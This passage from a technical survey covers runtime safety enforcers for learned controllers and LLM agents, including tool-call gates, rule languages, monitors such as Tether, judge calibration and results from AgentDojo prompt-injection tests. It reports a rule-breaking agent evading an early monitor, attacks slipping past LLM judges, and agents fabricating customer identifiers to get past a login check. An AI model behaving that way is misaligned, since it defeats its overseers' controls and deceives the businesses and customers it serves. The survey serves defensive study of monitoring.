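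*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, which also tests recoverability during operation. The enforcer simulates the policy's action and then up to N steps of the backup controller. It allows the action if the simulated plant safely reaches a region where the backup can provably hold it, such as a standstill. Engineers need to verify the backup only within that region. The part of the backup that brings the plant there can be a trained network, because the enforcer simulates it each time it checks an action.

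The computation needed for each check is proportional to N. Stopping from 20.3 metres per second takes 34 control periods, so with N = 20 the enforcer would never let the car travel that fast, however large the gap. If a simulation takes too long, the enforcer can stop it and treat the state as unrecoverable. The method suits streets that engineers could not model in advance, because the simulation can include whatever obstacles the sensors report. However, Bastani assumes accurate perception and a known, deterministic plant. If the plant could respond in several ways, simulating one run would not be enough.

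A control barrier function measures how far inside the safe region the plant is. In the braking example it could be h = g − v²/12. The enforcer requires that

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state)

where γ is a constant above 0 and at most 1. Among the actions that meet this condition, it selects the one closest to the policy's choice. A barrier certificate of the kind used before deployment is a proof about one fixed policy, but here it is enough that some available action meets the condition in every state.

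Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 36 metres, and the policy outputs an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. Simplex would brake at 6 for at least one period. With γ = 1, a barrier function would only reduce the acceleration to about 1.96. With γ = 0.1, it would make the car brake at about 5.2, because a smaller γ requires the car to slow down sooner.

The enforcer has to solve an optimisation problem in every period to find the closest permitted action. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) review the difficulties in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The problem is manageable if the plant's equations are linear in the action, but otherwise it is hard to guarantee an answer in time. Limits on the motors or brakes can leave no action that meets the condition, and finding a valid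 function for a nonlinear plant with such limits is still an open problem. The enforcer may also switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which wears out the machinery.

| Enforcer | Needed in advance | Work in each control period | Lost performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Plant model, verified backup and the set S | Predict the next state and test whether it is in S | The backup takes over completely, often for longer than necessary |
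| Shield from a finite model | Finite model covering everything the plant can do | Look up the permitted actions | Little within the model, more if states are coarsely rounded |
| Model predictive shielding | Accurate simulator, a backup and a verified resting region | Simulate up to N steps | Blocks actions from which the backup cannot recover within N steps |
| Control barrier function | Plant equations and a valid function | Solve an optimisation problem | Changes actions only slightly, but a poor function restricts the plant |

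Some designers blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. This gives a smoother handover, but Jäger and colleagues note that the commands can cancel out. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the averaged command may send the system straight into it.

### Tests in simulation and on real machines

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, derived the backup from the policy. They searched for a short program that imitated the network, then proved the program safe with an invariant, which served as S. They tested 15 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks the network never failed and the enforcer never intervened. In each of the other eight, the network failed between 8 and 371 times on its own and never failed with the enforcer.

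The proof rules out failures if the simulation matches the model, so the number of interventions is more informative than the absence of failures. A pendulum controller that had failed 60 times without the enforcer needed only 65 interventions with it. An oscillator with 18 state variables needed 93,703, or almost 2% of all steps, and 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The enforcer increased running time by 2% to 21%. The combined system outperformed the backup program alone. When balancing a pole on a cart, it settled in an average of 681 steps, compared with 1,913 for the program.

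On real hardware, engineers may leave out part of the construction. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied Simplex to a pendulum with a control period of 4 milliseconds. Their monitor tested whether the current state was in S, without predicting the next one. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires this prediction, but omitted it because time was short and S was much smaller than R. The omission caused no failures in their experiments, but the induction proof does not cover this system, because one bad command could take the pendulum out of R before the monitor reacts. They also checked the boundary of S by simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no errors, but note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

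In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used simulation to estimate R for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran a simple path-following backup from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths, and chose S so that the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path in these runs. They then tested learned policies, including one whose training they had deliberately cut short, on a square track in a more detailed simulator.

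| Controller on the square track | Largest deviation (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Poorly trained policy alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Poorly trained policy with Simplex | 0.936 | 0.500 |

Simplex kept both policies within the limit, but both exceeded the predicted deviation of 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger deviation to sharp corners, which the earlier simulations had not covered. On this track, the combined system was hardly faster than the backup alone, partly because the backup kept control for 12.45 seconds after each intervention, the longest recovery time in the simulations. On a gently curving track, the fully trained policy was as fast with Simplex as without it.

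In their 2026 study, Jäger and colleagues replaced the sampling with a proof. They found an ellipse of states from which the backup provably returns to the path. They then divided the other states into cells and used Taylor models to prove for each cell that the robot reaches the ellipse without straying more than 1 metre. Because R depends on how sharply the path bends, they computed a separate set for each range of curvature, and the enforcer uses only the sets that apply to the path ahead. Verifying one backup took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

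The tests of the enforcer reversed the policy's steering and used two backups, separately and together. They also varied how far ahead the enforcer predicted the robot's position, assuming the robot held the proposed action. One control period lasts 0.05 seconds. The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres, across all configurations of each test.

| Test | 1 period ahead | 5 periods | 10 periods | 15 periods |
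|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the same equations as the proof | 0.98 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | 3.28 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Real robot, circular paths | 11.44 | 2.31 | 1.11 | 0.68 |

The induction proof's rule, which predicts one period ahead, kept the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs that used the same equations, but the real robot strayed by more than 11 metres. Only the 15-period horizon kept the real robot within the limit in every configuration. Jäger and colleagues found this horizon by trial, so the evidence for the real robot comes from tests, not from the proof. The enforcer also checks only the state at the end of the horizon, so it would not detect the robot leaving S and returning before then. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and actuator delay to the model so that a proof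 could determine the margin.

The enforcer's computation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond period. In three runs on an urban track, with a network trained on human driving and a 12-period horizon, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the backup never had control for more than about a second at a time.

### Where the hard questions return

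A state belongs to R if the plant, starting there under the backup's control, never reaches a forbidden state. Deciding whether a state belongs to R is the reachability problem from the section on neural-network controllers, so no algorithm can compute R for every possible backup. Engineers avoid the problem by choosing a backup such as full braking, for which R has a simple formula, or by using a smaller set S in place of R.

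There is also no general algorithm for computing an enforcer that blocks no more than necessary. Könighofer and colleagues state this without proof for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching. Whether an action is safe may depend on whether a two-counter machine that it starts ever stops, which is the same problem that ruled out the early detector in the previous section. Researchers therefore work with simpler plants or accept that the enforcer will block some safe actions.

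Even a conservative S can take a lot of computation to find when the state is continuous. The delivery robot's verification divided only two state variables, the robot's distance from the path and its heading, into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Describing S with a formula avoids the cells, but more flexible formulas take more computation. When Zhu and colleagues raised the degree of their polynomials from 4 to 8, interventions on the pendulum fell by about a quarter. For a self-driving car, interventions fell by only 4%, while the added running time rose from 7% to 27%. For a platoon of eight cars, the search for a degree-8 invariant found nothing within two hours.

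#### Incomplete observations

An enforcer receives only measurements of the state, so it has to check every state consistent with them. Suppose the braking car's speedometer may be wrong by 0.5 metres per second and its distance sensor by 1 metre. If the speedometer reads 20 metres per second, the enforcer must assume a speed of 20.5 and a gap 1 metre shorter than the measured one. The smallest measured gap at which it can let the car accelerate then rises from 36.4 to 39.1 metres.

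The enforcer may also fail to detect the obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a laser-based detector that provably finds an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The detector is therefore certain to find low obstacles only at short range, which limits the car's safe speed. If it reliably finds the lowest relevant obstacle from 40 metres, the car in the braking example must stay below about 21 metres per second to have one period to react and still stop in time.

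#### Delayed actions

If the brakes take an extra 0.3 seconds to respond, a car travelling at 20.3 metres per second needs another 6.1 metres to stop. An enforcer can handle a known delay by treating commands that have not yet taken effect as part of the state. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) shows that designing a controller this way can become undecidable if the number of pending commands has no limit.

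A timed automaton models a plant with finitely many modes and some clocks whose readings determine when the plant can change mode. The controller schedules actions that take effect after known delays. If unlimited actions can be pending, no algorithm can decide for every such plant whether some controller can keep it out of the forbidden modes. Nor can any algorithm decide for every such plant whether some controller can bring it to a goal. Both results hold even with one clock, one possible delay and no events outside the controller's control.

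The proof simulates a two-counter machine whose counters are the number of pending actions labelled Z and the number labelled O. Whenever an action takes effect, the controller schedules it again, so the whole list repeats once per time unit. The controller adds one to the Z counter by scheduling an extra Z, and subtracts one by not rescheduling a Z. The counters have no maximum because the model allows any number of actions within one time unit.

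Larsen and Zimmermann give an algorithm that always produces an answer when the number of pending actions has a fixed limit, though it may take doubly exponential time. A digital controller that sends one command every 0.1 seconds, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, never has more than four actions pending, so the undecidability result does not apply to it. The theorem is also about whether a suitable controller exists, which an engineer who already has a verified backup does not need to determine.

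Delay combined with uncertainty can also make a task impossible. In one example, a box on a conveyor spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station, and a piston must push it off at the last one. The controller can schedule the push 22 seconds ahead, when the box is two stations away. The box will reach the piston within 20 seconds and stay until at least 24, so the push is certain to work. If the box can spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, it may be gone after 18 seconds or may not arrive until 20. No strategy then guarantees success with the two available delays, 13 and 22 seconds.

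### Vehicles that are safe but stuck

A car that never moves meets the requirement to avoid collisions, at least with stationary obstacles. Bastani points out that if the backup can only hold a robot at rest, then R contains only resting states and the enforcer will never let the robot move. A car can also get stuck after an intervention. Suppose it has stopped just short of a parked van and the policy proposes to drive forward. The enforcer blocks the action. Because the state has not changed, a deterministic policy without memory will keep proposing the same action forever.

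Bansal and colleagues measured this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They replayed actions that a driving network had chosen on an empty road, so the car behaved as if it had missed an obstacle. They ran each configuration ten times. With an obstacle in its own lane, the unprotected car crashed every time. An earlier enforcer, Perception Simplex, prevented every crash by stopping the car, which ended the run. With an obstacle nearby in the next lane, the unprotected car completed all ten runs safely, but the car with Perception Simplex completed only one because the enforcer treated the obstacle as a threat.

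Their new enforcer, Synergistic Simplex, also uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. It completed seven of the ten runs with the obstacle in the next lane and had no collisions in either test. But the guarantee now depends on the lane estimate, which comes from an unverified network. Bansal and colleagues argue that safe driving requires correct lane detection anyway. However, if the network both misses an obstacle and misplaces the lane boundary, the new enforcer may fail to respond where the old one would have braked.

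The enforcer can also avoid unnecessary stops by giving the policy a chance to correct its plan. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, the enforcer sent the location of the missed obstacle to the planner and checked the new plan before resorting to a stop. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The safety guarantee still holds because the enforcer checks the second plan as strictly as the first. This method helps only if the planner can respond before the car has to brake.

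A vehicle can also keep moving and still fail its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated cars that had to pass checkpoints and stay out of restricted areas on limited fuel. It introduced faults into the high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and ran 108 simulations per method. The success rate was 44% both without an enforcer and with a Simplex enforcer that checked only driving safety. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still be completed raised the rate to 73%.

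Completing a mission within a fuel budget is a safety requirement, because running out of fuel is visible in a finite trace. The induction proof would therefore apply if the backup could complete the mission from every state in S. Tsai and Hariri's backup slows down and keeps to its lane, which does not ensure that the mission is completed, so their monitor makes success more likely but does not guarantee it.

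Designers can also reduce how often the enforcer intervenes. In their 2026 study, Jäger and colleagues combined a backup that could recover from more states with one that returned to the path faster. In simulation, the robot could stray 0.44 metres on average before the enforcer took over, compared with 0.39 metres with the faster backup alone. Another option is to train the policy with the enforcer active. Könighofer and colleagues report that several studies found this can improve performance when the safety requirement and the task do not conflict.

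Some systems leave the decision to restart to a person. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that limits its speed near obstacles and stops if it gets too close. The learned controller then cannot resume until a human operator acknowledges the stop. A rover in a laboratory corridor can wait, but a car stopped in a motorway lane may be in danger until the operator responds.

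## Building an enforcer for a software agent

An enforcer for a software agent seldom needs a backup controller, because blocking an action, such as a bank transfer, usually leaves things as they were. Applying the rules is harder. A program can check some rules exactly, such as a spending cap, but others, such as a ban on sending private data to strangers, need a judgement that may be wrong.

### A gate on tool calls

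Suppose an assistant handles a user's email and payments. The language model inside it writes tool calls, such as transfer(Anna, 100), and the gate passes each one on or refuses it. Suppose the gate enforces Ray's daily limit on transfers to each recipient. If the limit is 500 euros and Anna has already received 420 today, the gate works as follows:

1. The model proposes transfer(Anna, 100).
2. The gate reads the date from a clock that the model cannot change, and looks up the total for Anna and that date.
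3. Since 420 + 100 is more than 500, the gate blocks the call. The total stays at 420 because no money has moved.
4. If the model then proposes 80 euros, the gate allows the call and raises the total to 500.

The gate keeps a separate total for each recipient each day, so it never has to reset a counter. Ray's rule against sending anything after the user revokes access is even simpler, because the gate only has to store whether the user has done so.

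*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, the event is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider its plan.

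The conditions in AgentSpec are ordinary Python functions, so they are only as reliable as their code. Looking up a recipient in a list gives an exact answer, but searching a script for a deletion command can miss one written in an unexpected way.

### Checking the rulebook

A company with dozens of rules will also want to check the rules themselves, including whether a rule set ever blocks anything, since a typo could produce a rule that never applies. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero.

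The proof turns any two-counter machine into a rule set that stores the machine's current line and its two counters. Each time the agent performs an action called "tick", the rule set runs one line of the machine's program, but it forbids any tick that would take the machine to STOP. The rule set therefore blocks a tick if and only if the machine stops. In the section on neural-network controllers, machine B's rule set would block the second tick, and machine A's would never block anything.

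A gate can easily enforce either rule set because each tick requires only one line of the program, whereas the undecidable question is about every sequence of actions the agent might ever take.

Real rules would not mention ticks, but counters that go both up and down, such as a count of unpaid invoices, are common. Two totals that only grow, such as money received and money spent, can have the same effect if a rule may compare them, because their difference can fall as well as rise. Like the earlier two-counter proofs, this proof needs counters with no maximum. A spending total that refunds can reduce causes no undecidability if the rules always keep it between 0 and 500 whole euros, because it then has only 501 possible values.

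Ray also describes a restricted language in which the question is decidable and belongs to PSPACE. Counters in this language can only increase. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but never with another counter. Each recipient's totals must also be independent of everyone else's. Two observations then make the problem finite:

- A total that has passed 500 can never come back down, so a checker can treat all higher values as one. In whole euros, that leaves 502 cases.
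- Anna's total depends only on transfers to Anna. If some sequence of actions exceeds her limit, deleting all the other actions leaves a shorter sequence that also exceeds it. The checker therefore needs to consider only one recipient, however many there are.

The search may still take a long time. Ten separate counters with a limit of 500 give about 10²⁷ combinations.

| Rule | What the gate stores | In Ray's restricted language? |
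|---|---|---|
| Log in before opening an account | Who has logged in | Yes |
| At most 500 euros per recipient per day | A growing total for each recipient and day | Yes, if a trusted clock supplies the day |
| At most 20 emails an hour | A growing count for each hour | Yes, if a trusted clock supplies the hour |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Whether the user has revoked access | Yes |
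| Keep spending minus refunds under a limit | A total that can fall | No, but decidable if the total has a minimum and a maximum |
| Never pay out more than has come in | Two growing totals | No, because the rule compares them |
| Send no personal data to strangers | A list of approved recipients | Only if the gate can treat a judge's answer as correct |

### Proofs about one rule set

A company can still prove that its own rule set works. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that issue terminal commands.

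The text of a command may not show what it will do, especially if it starts a script. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records its requests to the operating system. From these records, it infers a list of actions such as reading, copying and uploading. If the rules permit every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. It also holds back the command's network traffic and checks each request against the rules before releasing it.

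The rules use labels that follow the data. Suppose a company's inventory is labelled Sensitive and a status report is labelled Public. The agent may upload the report. If it then copies the inventory into the report, the report becomes Sensitive, and Tether blocks the same upload command it allowed before. The agent's working memory also has a label, which rises to match the most confidential thing the agent has read.

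Sistla and colleagues tested a set of 24 rules and proved seven properties of it in Lean, for runs of any length. One property is that Secret data never enters the agent's memory if none is there at the start. The proof is by induction. Only two kinds of action can raise the memory's label, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the rules forbid both when the source is Secret, so each permitted action leaves the memory at Sensitive or below. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checks every step and would reject an invalid proof.

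These proofs are about the actions that Tether infers. If Tether doesn't detect that a command copied a file, the label does not follow the data and the proof no longer describes the real computer. Sistla and colleagues tested for such gaps, including with an agent instructed to break the rules. That agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. After they fixed faults such as the handling of files with more than one name, it succeeded in none against the third version.

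They also replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews the agent's actions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode with its default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 |

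Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace and model every action, which excludes background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so a fresh set of runs would be a fairer test. Of the 74 false alarms, 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents.

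Some harmful actions, such as sabotaging a program that the agent has permission to edit, break no rule about where data may go. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a language model to inspect the content.

### Checking the workflow or checking each call

A company can also examine an agent's workflow before deployment. If the workflow is a fixed diagram of steps, a program can check, for example, that every path to "transfer money" passes through "ask a person for approval". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one of AgentProof, a tool that performs such checks. Of the 18 workflows AgentProof examined, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a requirement for human approval. It checked diagrams with up to 5,000 steps in less than a second.

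A workflow that passes the check satisfies the checked property on every path, but the method needs a finite diagram in advance. Dantas and colleagues mostly consider agents that choose each call after seeing the result of the last one. Runtime rules work for these agents because the rules need only the current call and the history. However, checking one call does not establish whether the agent will be able to finish the task within the rules.

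AgentSpec shows that hand-written runtime rules can stop many unsafe actions when the people writing them know the risks. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and used rules written for those categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the 89 programs that were not flagged, 58 were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the fault the instructions had asked for. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. For a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, while the success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took milliseconds.

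Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well, catching 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the robot's hazards. A model may also write a rule that is grammatically valid but doesn't mean what was intended. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on translating planning problems from English into a formal language, in which 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were valid but only 24.8% were correct. The best specially trained model got 34.2% correct. A proof based on a mistranslated rule guarantees the wrong thing, whether the proof covers a workflow or a single call.

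*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) combines proof before deployment with checks at runtime. A language model turns a request in English into a Python function that allows or blocks actions, and a formal statement of what the function must do. A verifier proves that the function meets the statement, and the function then checks every action the agent proposes. Miculicich and colleagues note that a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original request.

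At runtime, another language model extracts the function's inputs, such as the recipient's name, from the agent's text. The proof covers what the function does with its inputs, but not whether those inputs are right. If the model extracts the wrong name, the function will correctly apply the rule to the wrong person. For a structured call such as transfer(Anna, 100), the company can avoid this problem by reading the fields directly.

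In tests with four language models, VeriGuard stopped every attack. A simpler guard that asked a language model whether each action complied did too, but agents with VeriGuard completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their tasks. Miculicich and colleagues attribute this difference to VeriGuard blocking only the malicious part of an action. In a breakdown by stage, the steps before the formal proof had already reduced successful attacks to zero, so this benchmark cannot show how much the proof contributes.

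### Rules that need judgement

No list of fields can determine whether an email contains personal data, so a gate for this rule usually uses a judge, often another language model, to score how likely the proposed email is to break the rule. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. Its miss rate, β, is the share of violations it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks.

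Lowering the threshold reduces misses but blocks more harmless emails. For any given miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, gives the lowest false-block rate achievable from the judge's scores. Ray points out that extra software around the judge cannot improve on this limit without new information. The limit also depends on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, missed 15% of violations in Ray's own set of tool calls and 46% of attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with almost the same false-block rate.

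Small miss rates add up over a long run, as small gaps in monitoring do. If an agent attempts H violations and the judge misses each one independently with probability β, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

If the judge misses 2% of violations (β = 2%), the probability that it misses at least one in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If only one action in ten is a violation, on average, the probability over 20 actions falls to about 4%. To keep the probability below 5% when all 20 actions are violations, the judge may miss no more than about 0.26% of them.

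In practice, misses are not independent. A judge that catches an email once will probably catch it again, so the formula is too pessimistic when an agent resends the same email. But an agent that keeps rewording its request gives the judge a new chance to fail each time.

### Calibrating the threshold

Ray uses a method called conformal risk control to choose a threshold with a guarantee. To keep the probability of any violation below δ in a run of H steps, it is enough to keep the miss rate at each step below δ/H, because the probability of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. This holds whether or not the misses are independent. The method has four steps:

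1. Collect n examples of violations and have the judge score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate (n + 1)δ/H, round it down to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.
4. If k is 0, block everything.

If a new violation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. The gate misses the violation only if its score is below the k-th lowest. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ/H.

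For δ = 10% and 20 steps, the target is 0.5% per step, so the company needs at least 199 examples before the method permits any action. With fewer, the guarantee still holds, but only because the gate blocks every action. Ray encountered this with 23 judges on AgentDojo, which has only 35 violations to divide between calibration and testing. At a target of 5% for a single step, the method blocked every action for all 23 judges. At 10%, Google's Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant actions.

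The company can also calibrate on whole runs rather than single actions. The target is then δ instead of δ/H, but each example has to be a complete run.

The guarantee holds only if the examples and the violations during deployment are like random draws from the same pool. It is also an average over possible sets of examples and possible runs, so a gate calibrated on an unlucky set may do worse. If the company collected its examples from careless mistakes, the guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks. Text that a judge reads can mislead it, and an attacker will prefer whatever the judge scores too low. The spending limit does not have this weakness because the gate checks it by comparing two numbers, without using a judge.

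### What an agent does after a block

Ray tested two gates on a small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, while it worked as an agent. Each condition had 949 AgentDojo runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The stricter gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a low threshold, and the lighter one used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
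|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most of the attacks but refused nearly four calls in five. The lighter gate hardly affected the agent's work, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant across the whole benchmark. Of the 949 runs, 560 involved office tasks in which no attack succeeded even without a gate. In those runs, the stricter gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

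Blocking an action also changes what the agent proposes next. It may try again, choose another tool or give up. Ray repeated the 389 runs in the other three groups of tasks and compared the results run by run. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can lead the agent into a new attack. Some of them may be due to chance, because repeating the same runs without any gate changed the number of successful attacks from 45 to 38.

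The theoretical argument does not depend on these counts. Suppose two agents each propose two actions, and the judge gives every action the same score. The first action is a violation half of the time. If it is carried out, the second is always compliant, so the two agents produce identical logs without a gate. If the first action is blocked, agent A's second action is always compliant, but agent B's is a violation half of the time. A gate that must let no violation through has to block the first action of both agents, and then B's second action but not A's. On average, it blocks 0.5 compliant actions per run for A and 1 for B.

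Since the ungated logs are the same, no analysis of them can predict this difference, however many runs they contain, so the company has to run the agent with the gate in place. Ray also shows that the gate can work better if it records what it has blocked. In a two-step model, retries were violations 60% of the time after a high-scoring proposal and 2% of the time after a low-scoring one, although the judge gave all retries the same score. With at most 5% of runs allowed to be unsafe, a gate that stored the first score blocked 0.55 compliant actions per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only the current score and the step number.

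Some agents rarely recover from a block. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two small open models on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The enforcement system intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The recovery rate after a block ranged from 21% on simpler tasks to almost zero on complex retail ones. In many of the tasks they completed by breaking a rule, the models made up customer identifiers to get past the login step. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study in a narrow domain. They suggest checking each identifier against the real records, which would turn this part of the problem into an exact rule.

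How the enforcer responds to a violation makes a large difference. Miculicich and colleagues compared five responses, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent which rule it broke and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
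| Ask for a new plan and also block the offending call | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that receives only an explanation can still continue with the attack, and an agent that is only blocked often can't finish its task. With both a block and an explanation, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without an attack (61.7%).

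## Judging whether the combined system is safe enough to deploy

With an enforcer, a failure normally requires both an unsafe proposal from the policy and a mistake by the enforcer. Engineers can measure these two error rates separately, which may require far less testing than measuring the combined system's failure rate directly. But multiplying the two rates gives a misleading answer if a single cause can produce both errors.

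### Testing the parts or the whole

Suppose the cruise control's policy proposes an unsafe acceleration once per 100 hours, and the enforcer misses one unsafe proposal in 10,000. If the misses have nothing to do with whatever makes the policy go wrong, the failure rate is

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

or one failure per million hours.

An assessor could try to confirm a low failure rate by test driving. If the car fails p times per hour on average, the probability of seeing no failures in n hours is about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million hours, which is about 342 years for one car or 125 days for a thousand cars, driving day and night. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the test would have to last 4.7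 million hours. For reasons like these, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), consider it infeasible to establish the safety of self-driving cars by testing alone.

The same formula applies to the enforcer, with n as the number of unsafe proposals it receives. If it stops 30,000 in a row, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000.

However, a policy that makes one unsafe proposal per 100 hours takes 3 million hours to make 30,000. Testing the enforcer separately saves time only if engineers produce the proposals artificially, for example by putting a simulated car into many different states and commanding a dangerous action in each. Jäger and colleagues did something similar by reversing their policy's steering. The artificial proposals must resemble the ones the real policy would make.

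The assessor also needs to measure how often the policy proposes unsafe actions. If it makes 100 unsafe proposals in 10,000 hours, the 95% upper bound is about 118, or 0.0118 per hour. To bring the product of this bound and the bound on the enforcer's miss rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the enforcer would have to stop about 35,400 unsafe proposals without a miss. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the assessor can be only 90% confident in the product.

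A measured miss rate also depends on the policy, unlike the induction proofs for enforcers. A retrained policy may make unsafe proposals in different situations, where the enforcer misses more of them, so someone has to check whether the old test cases still represent the new policy's proposals.

### One fault that defeats both parts

Now suppose the policy and the enforcer read the same distance sensor. Once per 100,000 hours it reports a clear road when there is an obstacle ahead. The policy then proposes to accelerate, and the enforcer allows it because the gap appears to be large. The total failure rate becomes

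10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

which is eleven times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The 30,000 tests of the enforcer would not reveal it if the sensor worked in all of them, whereas 3 million hours of driving would produce about 33 failures.

If the enforcer missed a tenth as many proposals, the total would fall by only 8%, to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Giving the enforcer its own sensor helps much more, though fog or mud may still affect both sensors. If one in a hundred of the original faults also affects the second sensor, the total falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, including 10⁻⁷ from shared faults.

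The policy and the enforcer can also share a power supply, a clock, a software library or a designer's mistaken assumption. Bansal and colleagues look for shared faults by drawing a vehicle's software as a graph, with arrows from each function to those that depend on it. They call two functions independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other, as with lane detection and obstacle detection. But both functions read the same sensors, and a dirty sensor could cause errors in both, so an assessor also has to look for common ancestors in the graph.

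A common-cause failure may leave no trace in the enforcer's log before the accident, because the enforcer detects nothing wrong and never intervenes. Engineers therefore need another way to detect bad data. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), written mainly for drones, requires two kinds of check before data reach the enforcer. The first rejects invalid values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. The second checks separately measured quantities against a known model of how they should relate.

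Suppose the car is approaching an obstacle at 8 metres per second. The measured gap should shrink by 0.8 metres every tenth of a second. Comparing successive readings with this rate soon reveals a sensor stuck at 60 metres, but not one that always reads 10 metres too high, because its readings shrink at the correct rate. Only another measurement of the distance would reveal that error.

### Unrepresentative tests and missed deadlines

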